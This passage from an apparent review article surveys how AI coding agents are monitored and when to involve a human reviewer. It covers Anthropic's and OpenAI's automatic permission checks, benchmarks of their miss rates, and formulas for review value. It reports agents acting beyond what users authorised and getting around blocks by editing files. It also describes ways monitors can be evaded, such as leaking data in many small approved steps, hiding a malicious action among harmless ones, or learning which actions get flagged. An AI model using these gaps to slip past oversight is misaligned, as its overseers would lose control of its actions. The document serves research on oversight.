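| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
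| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous and the classifier caught them at the same rate as the overeager actions, the first stage alone would block about 9 dangerous actions and 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, raising precision from 1% to 17%. The second stage would let through about one more dangerous action but avoid about 800 false alarms. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses among 52 overeager actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

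The default rules cover actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review and affect other people's work. Users can clear most blocks by asking for the specific action. According to Anthropic, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite the code's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few rules are absolute, including the one against sending private data outside. To send that data, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

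When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The return to asking for approval therefore depends on the number of blocks rather than the severity of the possible harm. One blocked attempt to delete a production database produces only a notification, while three blocked uploads in a row to an unfamiliar but harmless server make Claude Code start asking again. Users who want to approve certain commands themselves can write a rule that always requires a prompt.

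In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to force-push, even though the request doesn't mention force-pushing.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the automatic check with manual approval in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of the automatic ones. The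 rate was higher for manual approval at every severity level tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. About six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious harm, so the automatic check would do slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If the pipeline had flagged more manual sessions than automatic ones, the percentages would understate the check's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

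Users could also choose their mode, and those who chose automatic mode may have been doing different work. They may have run longer sessions, which would give the agent more chances to do harm and make the check look less effective. The study of 1,053 testers avoids these selection problems and also favours the check, but it used staged commands, so neither result gives a reliable estimate of how much harm the check prevents in practice.

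### A test with ambiguous requests

The check did much worse when Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests that have a clear purpose but often an unclear scope. The agent has to delete old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many items they could cover and whether they concern production systems. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also contains similar jobs that the agent must leave alone.

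An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they went beyond what the user had authorised. The check allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%.

The classifier never reviewed 93 of these changes because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder, and all 51 unsafe edits went through. Often, the usual command wasn't available, so the agent edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70.3%). At that rate, it would still have missed about 70% of all the unsafe actions if it had reviewed the file edits too.

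The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones, so it didn't distinguish between them on these requests. This is partly because the agent retried some blocked commands one item at a time, which added false alarms. The check became stricter when requests involved production systems, but not much more accurate. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

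Ji and colleagues used fixed rules to list the items each request authorised, based on details such as the ticket number, owner and system involved. Claude Opus then compared each action with the list. A person independently labelled a random sample of 50 actions and agreed with Claude on 44. All six disagreements concerned file edits. Either the edit had no clear target, or the labellers disagreed about whether editing a file was an acceptable way to change an authorised item. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing those six labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. This figure understates the uncertainty, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels.

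The test also used simulated tools and counted a change to a local record as a change to the real job or file. At a company that keeps its real records elsewhere, such an edit might do nothing. This difference matters more where project files control live systems, as they often do in cloud computing.

### Why the miss rates differ

The published miss rates come from very different collections of actions.

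| Test | Dangerous actions included | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's internal sessions | Overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% | 0.4% |
| AmPermBench, reviewed actions | Actions on unauthorised items that resembled authorised ones | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | The same, including file edits | 81.0% | 19.8% |

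Anthropic's internal set contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it probably leaves out many subtle ones. AmPermBench focuses on subtle cases, many of which depend on information that the classifier doesn't receive. For example, the agent can list the jobs and see who owns each one, but the classifier doesn't receive that list because it is a tool output. A command to cancel a colleague's job then looks almost the same as one to cancel the user's own.

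Both sets of figures can therefore be correct. Ji and colleagues say their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Predicting a particular team's miss rate would require knowing how often its requests are ambiguous, which neither test measures. The AmPermBench results also date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and given it more information.

### OpenAI's automatic review

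Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and websites it can use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a second agent that decides whether Codex may do something outside those limits. The reviewer is meant to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords, weakening security or causing irreversible damage. Actions the sandbox permits go ahead without review.

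The sandbox boundary removes most actions from review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

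Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But hostile text in the tool outputs also reaches the reviewer.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that planted instructions for the agent to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers still found ways to mislead it, and they don't present it as a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, compared with 19.03% with full access. The sandbox and the reviewer so seem to have stopped about two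 thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again. As with Anthropic's check, these limits depend on the number of refusals, not on how much harm each action could have done.

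### Running the command first

Wu and colleagues observe a command's effects instead of guessing them. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network disconnected. It records which files change, which protected files the command reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

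To test this, the researchers hid harmful behaviour in tools that users had asked an agent to run. They made 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also ran Claude Code's automatic check, but with a GLM agent and an OpenAI classifier, so the result doesn't measure how well Anthropic's models perform.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
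|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's check with other models | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| With predicted effects added | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| With observed effects added | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but with predictions the approver still blocked most of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. Observing the effects removes much of that uncertainty, so the approver no longer has to block every command that might be dangerous. In one task, a database shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB during what should have been a routine update, which showed that data had disappeared.

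These tasks suit Caper because the harm happens immediately and inside the workspace. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper. The approver's quality also matters. With a weaker model in that role, adding observed effects cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### Costs and blind spots

Caper adds little time or cost. Running commands in the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command, and the total cost per coding task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The harder requirement is a workspace that the software can copy and restore. Caper can't undo an email or a bank transfer, and with the network disconnected, it can't observe what a remote server would have done. It also observes only one run, so it would miss harm that occurs later or only under different conditions.

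Anthropic's classifier needs an extra model call for each action it reviews, and some of its blocks are false alarms. Anthropic says that 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone could cause a block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 harmless actions.

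More context can help the classifier catch attacks. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more information about whether repositories were public and whether the agent had unsaved work. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier still lacks some information. It treats a repository as private unless it has evidence otherwise, and it may not receive the output of a command that would show whether the repository is public.

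Reviewing only actions that cross a sandbox boundary can also miss serious harm done inside the sandbox. If an agent deletes the only copy of a report from a folder it is allowed to edit, OpenAI's reviewer never examines the deletion. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison partly because most of the harm in their tests would have happened inside its sandbox.

Sequences of harmless-looking actions are difficult for all these systems. Anthropic's classifier receives earlier tool calls, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script's contents. But the limits that return control to a person count only blocked actions, so an agent that leaks a database in 100 approved parts would never reach them. Sahoo's budget also counts approved actions. A team could use it alongside a classifier and score each action by its effects instead of the tool's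 name.

### Does adding uncertainty help?

The available experiments give only indirect evidence. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a small model and hands steps to a larger one when it expects to fail. On 52 test tasks, a predictor that used only token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.565, compared with 0.829 when it also used other information, such as the format of the tool call and the risk of the action. Removing risk from the full set raised the AUROC to 0.886. That makes sense if risky steps aren't especially difficult, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. The experiment didn't test the full predictor without token uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty improved the predictions.

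*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) compares uncertainty and consequence more directly, using a system that decides which questions to ask before making a medical diagnosis. When the system chose questions to reduce clinical risk rather than entropy, it made fewer severe omissions and asked fewer questions. In a related test, planning around risk improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points overall and by 6.8 points in the cases with the highest initial entropy. Uncertainty may therefore help identify cases where more information would be useful, while consequence is a better guide to what to ask.

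Neither experiment tried to detect harmful tool calls. A suitable test would add action entropy to a permission classifier and measure whether the classifier caught more harmful actions at the same false-positive rate. Any improvement would most likely come on ambiguous requests. An agent that has to guess which of three similar jobs to cancel might choose differently each time, and that variation could show that the user's request didn't specify which one. If the agent picks the same wrong job every time, action entropy will be low, and the classifier will still need information about who owns the job.

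## Turning a signal into a decision to call a person

An agent that is unsure which job to cancel has reason to ask a person only if cancelling the wrong one would matter, the person is likely to know the right one, and the answer is worth the interruption.

### The value of a review

Suppose an action has a probability p of being a mistake, and a mistake causes a loss L if it goes ahead. A reviewer would catch and correct the mistake with probability r, and asking costs c, which includes the person's time and the delay to the agent. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With a review, the mistake gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is p(1 − r)L + c. The difference is the *review value*:

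V = pL − [p(1 − r)L + c] = pLr − c

A review is worthwhile when V is positive, that is, when p exceeds c/(rL). The table applies the formula to four actions, with r = 0.8 and c = 2.

| Action | p | L | Expected loss without review | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a file | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Sending an email | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Reading a file | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | −2.0 |
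| Deleting a database | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 14 |

A monitor that ranked these actions by the chance of a mistake would put the file name first and the deletion last. If it ranked them by review value instead, the deletion would come first and the email second, and a reviewer would never see the other two.

A rule that Chow published in 1970 shows when ranking by uncertainty is correct. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a classifier can answer or abstain, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty λ for abstaining. It should abstain when the probability of its best answer is below 1 − λ, which means that its probability of error, p, is above λ. The review-value formula gives the same rule if L = 1, r = 1 and c = λ. Reviewing the most uncertain cases first is therefore right when every mistake does equal harm and reviewers are equally good at catching all of them. This is roughly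 true of a program that sorts handwritten digits, but not of an agent that both names files and deletes databases.

Later research on *learning to defer* replaced the fixed penalty for abstaining with the expert's expected loss. The system defers only when the expert's expected loss is lower than its own by more than the cost of asking. If the expert's expected loss is p(1 − r)L, this rule is the same as requiring a positive review value.

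Review value is also a simple case of the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before making a choice, as is the option value in the earlier backup example. If a reviewer can't find out who owns a job, r is close to zero, and asking wastes time however uncertain the agent is.

The formula compares a review with letting the agent go ahead, but software can also refuse an action without asking anyone. Suppose a correct deletion is worth 5. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −15.1. A review raises this by 14, to −1.1, but refusing gives 0, so the software should refuse. If a correct deletion is worth 50, going ahead has an expected value of 29 and a review raises this to 43, so the software should ask for a review.

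### When the estimates are wrong

Before subtracting the cost of asking, a review of the deletion is worth 16, compared with 4.8 for the email. If a monitor underestimates either p or L for the deletion by more than a factor of 3.3, the email ranks first. If it underestimates either by more than a factor of eight, the deletion's estimated review value is negative and nobody reviews it. Smaller errors in both can have the same effect. For example, halving p and dividing L by five gives an estimated review value of −0.4.

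Overestimating the loss from a mistake can also rank actions wrongly. If a monitor set the possible loss from a bad file name at 50, the choice of name would have a review value of 18 and rank above the deletion, which has 14.

Errors of this size are normal because p is hard to measure when mistakes are rare. If 2% of deletions are mistakes, there is a 36% chance that a team's last 50 deletions include none. The deletion in the table is worth reviewing if p is above 0.25%. To show with 95% confidence that p is lower than that, the team would need about 1,200 deletions in a row without a mistake. For actions that could cause very large losses, a rule that the agent must always ask a person may therefore be safer than relying on an estimate of p.

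The value of r matters just as much, and 0.8 may be too high. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. With r = 0.136, the value of reviewing the deletion falls from 14 to 0.7, and the value of reviewing the email falls to −1.2.

### Why equal risk can call for different decisions

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure may not show whether to intervene. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs with the same failure score of 0.82. In the first, a more capable agent could take over and finish the task. In the second, the task can no longer succeed whoever takes over, so the best choice is to quit. The runs have the same p and L but a different r, and a monitor that uses only the failure score has to treat them alike.

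What matters is the advantage of intervening at point h in the run,

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

where Q is the expected value of the outcome after each choice. The probability of failure depends only on what happens if the agent continues, so it leaves out half of the comparison.

Normal records include only the outcome of the choice made. Zhang and colleagues compared the alternatives in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They returned small agents to the same point in a run and tried each option: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert planning program, or quitting. A success scored 1 and a failure −1, with small deductions for handing over and for each step, while quitting scored 0. Regret is again how far the chosen option's score falls below that of the best option.

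They then trained predictors to choose between the options. Most of the comparison kept everything the same except what the predictor learned to predict.

| What the predictor learned | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Value of letting the agent continue | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 |
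| Values of both handing over and continuing | 0.069 |

Changing the prediction target from failure to the value of handing over cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Predicting the advantage did slightly worse because quitting is best only when both options have low values, and the difference between those values doesn't show whether they are low. The last row also used a different decision rule because it had two predictions to combine.

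Better calibration couldn't have achieved this. Calibration makes stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and common methods do this without changing the order of the scores. One such method cut the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, yet regret stayed at 0.318. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two were mixed all along the scale, so no threshold could separate them.

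The advantage persisted in 300 new tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced the expert program.

| Method | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Act on the predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% |

The best method completed more tasks with fewer interruptions. Its average score was still only 0.02, barely better than the −0.01 for quitting every task after one step. Part of the improvement may have come from better choices about when to quit.

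Gains were much smaller elsewhere. Regret fell by 0.076 in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, and by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. It fell by 0.019 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but that result was not statistically reliable. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention only asked the same model to answer again. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer instead, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited it. The gain on HotpotQA barely changed, perhaps because the failure score already contained most of the useful information.

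All of these experiments used programs or models as helpers, so they don't show how well one could predict the value of asking a person. The ALFWorld experiment shows the benefit of estimating where help would work, but it treated failure as equally serious in every ALFWorld task, while a real agent's mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they do. Like Grushin and colleagues' simulations, the method also depends on replays, which live systems don't allow.

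### When intervening does harm

The review-value formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct action. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a small model that predicted agents' task failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read.

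The result depended heavily on which model the agent used. MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of HotpotQA questions correctly without intervention, but at most 38.5% with it. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the model's success rate fell from 46.7% to 16.7% or lower. The same kinds of intervention lowered GLM-4.7's accuracy on HotpotQA by 0 to 4 percentage points.

To explain this, let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

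Δ = pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating these rates by running about 50 tasks both with and without intervention. In their pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if more than 82% of tasks failed, and about 89% did. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the gain with warnings was 2.8 points, which was smaller but statistically significant. But only about five of the 50 pilot tasks succeeded without intervention, so the estimate of d was very rough.

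Even if the system had predicted failures perfectly and intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotpotQA would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. All the observed harm there came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. A single rollback could make the agent abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search.

These interventions were automatic and added no new information about the task. A person might know which customer the user meant, or might block one command without disturbing the rest of the run. The measured values of r and d therefore don't apply to human review, but people can still reject correct actions, as players often did in Wauters's game.

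If a wrongly rejected action costs G, the full review value is

V = pLr − (1 − p)dG − c

Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of correct database deletions, and each of these rejections causes a loss of 30. The value of review falls from 14 to about 11, so asking is still worthwhile. For a routine command with a very small p, losses from the same rate of wrongful rejections could easily exceed the benefit of review.

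### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

An agent may also correct its own mistake before anyone could help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%). In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the mistake on the next step and later reopened the airline's website.

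Agents usually recovered from errors quickly, in a median of two steps in desktop and browser tasks and three in a separate set of web tasks, though one recovery took 78. In the desktop and browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later models may recover more often.

This reduces the value of reviewing mistakes that are easy to undo. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of filling in a form incorrectly, with a loss of 10 if the error remains. With r = 0.8 and c = 2, the review value is 0.4. If the agent would correct 55% of these errors itself before they caused harm, the review value falls to −0.9.

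But recovery in this study meant removing the error or the obstacle it created, which may not undo its effects. An agent that sends private data to the wrong customer can apologise and send the right file, but the first customer still has the data. Waiting for recovery makes sense only while the possible harm is reversible.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict at the moment of an error whether the agent would recover. Their best method scored 73% to 74% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recovery and non-recovery. Depending on the agent's model, it wrongly predicted recovery for 25% to 41% of the errors the agent didn't recover from, so a team that relied on it would leave many of those errors alone. The researchers didn't run any interventions, so they couldn't measure whether waiting worked better than helping.

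Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats waiting as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent decides at each step whether to continue or hand over to a stronger model. If the agent's only other choice is to finish the task itself, it should hand over when its estimated chance of success is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the chance that the stronger model succeeds, γ is the penalty for handing over, κ is the penalty for each further step and T − t is the number of steps left. With q = 0.9, γ = 2, L = 20 and no steps left, the threshold is 0.8. The optimal policy also accounts for the evidence that another step may provide about whether the agent needs help.

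A person who checks the agent's work for a specific error may be more useful than one who redoes it from scratch. In the database example, the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong. A person who took over the decision and was wrong 10% of the time would raise that risk to 10%, while a reviewer who caught 80% of mistakes and never rejected a correct action would cut it to 0.4%.

Shaikh proves that the extra loss from a poor decision depends on how badly calibrated the agent's estimate of success is, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues because Shaikh's model assumes that the helper's chance of success is the same at every point in the run, so the agent only needs to estimate its own. In ALFWorld, the value of help varied from point to point, and a well-calibrated failure score wasn't enough.

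### The reviewer as a limited resource

A reviewer may not have time to check every action with positive review value. If every review takes equally long, the reviewer should choose the actions with the largest pLr. If review times differ, the gain per minute is a better guide. Suppose checking the deletion takes ten minutes and checking an email takes one. Checking the deletion gains 1.6 per minute and checking an email gains 4.8, so if ten similar emails are waiting and the reviewer has only ten minutes, the reviewer should check the emails. The agent would then have to postpone the deletion.

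Reviewing too many actions can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and only 20% after 65.

Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. Sending fewer let more danger through again because the automated guard missed more. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions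 gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they began far below the perfect reliability in Turan's model. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the best review rate for a real team could be very different from 64%.

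If fatigue works roughly this way, the cost of asking, c, should include the harm to later reviews. In Turan's model, each review past a reviewer's capacity lowers r by 0.02. If the actions still waiting have a total expected loss of 200, one more review raises c by 0.02 × 200 = 4, from 2 to 6. The email in the earlier table would then have a review value of −1.2, but the deletion would still be well worth checking.

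Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious one rated only 45 safe.

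The reviewers weren't people, and their instructions gave them different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was inevitable. But people showed a similar level of agreement on a related question. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, people agreed 78% of the time about which conversations were high-stakes, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56 if chance agreement was 50%.

Some of this disagreement is about L instead of p. Two engineers can agree that an update has a 5% chance of taking down a test server and still disagree about whether the outage would matter. More accurate predictions won't settle this, so a team has to decide what it considers a serious loss.

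### Agents that decide when to ask

A team can let the agent decide when to ask a person instead of relying on a separate monitor. The agent then sets the threshold for asking, and models set very different ones. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint with a stated accuracy, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

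If a person's time costs c and a mistake costs L, the model should act when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's actual threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half of its decisions. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini therefore behaved as if a mistake cost about twice as much as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost 11 times as much, although nobody had told either model the costs. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, so they tended to ask even when the hint was almost certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

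The models also misjudged their own accuracy. They were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, since it behaved as if it were right 80% of the time and was right 78% of the time. But in individual situations, the accuracy implied by its behavior ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Telling a model how much worse a mistake is than asking for help was useful mainly when the model could also reason before deciding. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as asking. This raised its share of correct decisions about whether to ask only from 62% to 64%, but adding reasoning raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% when it had both the information and reasoning.

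Qwen3.5-9B made almost every decision correctly after being trained to write out the cost calculation, even on a kind of task that wasn't in its training data. However, the prompts stated both the accuracy and the relative costs. When the researchers removed the accuracy, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. The training taught it to apply the formula, but a deployed agent also has to estimate p and L, which is harder.

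Knowing what the agent is unsure about also helps. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how much important detail was missing from the request. An agent shopping for a shirt might be unsure because many shirts look suitable, in which case comparing the product descriptions may be enough. If it is unsure because the user never mentioned a size, the user can easily supply one, so r is high.

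Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two simulated environments and told agents to ask a question when the second number reached 0.5. Across five models, the F1 score for asking at the right times was about 0.28 higher than with a single confidence score. Performance still varied widely. In household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked a question in response to 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were about incomplete requests. In shopping tasks, those figures were 11% and 27%.

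The extra reporting may also have distracted the agents. Their average success rate across all tests fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the two numbers, and GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its actual success rate in every environment. Matsnev's method identifies a kind of question that the user can answer, but it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess would do. An agent might ask about the colour of a shirt but delete a database without asking, because the instruction to delete it seemed clear.

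### Why measuring misses requires random audits

Reviewers see only the actions that a monitor flags, so they can identify its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers find that nine are harmful. They would see the same 100 actions whether the other 9,900 included no harmful ones, which would mean the monitor caught everything, or 91, which would mean it caught only 9%.

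A team can get a fairer estimate of how many problems its monitor misses by having people check a random sample of the actions it allowed. Waiting for complaints is unreliable because many misses go unnoticed.

Such a sample has to be large when harm is rare. If a team checks 300 of the 9,900 unflagged actions and finds nothing harmful, it can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 1%, so as many as 99 harmful actions could have gone unflagged. If ten of the unflagged actions were harmful, the sample would have about a one in four chance of including any of them.

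The team can learn more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the risky actions. Suppose 200 of the unflagged actions change live data and 9,700 don't. The team could check 100 from the first group and 97 from the second. Each harmful action it found in the first group would represent two, so finding three would suggest about six in that group. Each one it found in the second would represent 100, so that estimate would be very rough, but those actions probably can't do as much damage. The team has to choose at random within each group, or it could easily check only the actions that already look suspicious.

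An audit of unflagged actions helps measure p, but it doesn't measure r, which is how often reviewers catch mistakes. To measure r, a team can insert staged dangerous actions into the normal queue without running them, as Anthropic did with its testers. The auditors can also miss harmful actions. If they recognise only 80% of them, the estimate of six misses should rise to 7.5.

Teams also need to test a review policy on cases they didn't use to choose it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 16 agent systems that answered questions about patients' medical records. They used one set of cases to choose a policy for which answers should go to a clinician, then tested that policy unchanged on other cases. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions correctly on its own and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% for agent and reviewer together, people had to check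 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, even though it was slightly more accurate on its own.

The results of a test like this apply only to the agent and kind of work it covered. If a team installs a new model or gives its agent access to another system, p, L and r can all change, so the team needs to keep auditing. Random selection also helps if an agent has learned which actions its monitor flags. The agent may be able to avoid those actions, but it can't predict which of the others someone will check.
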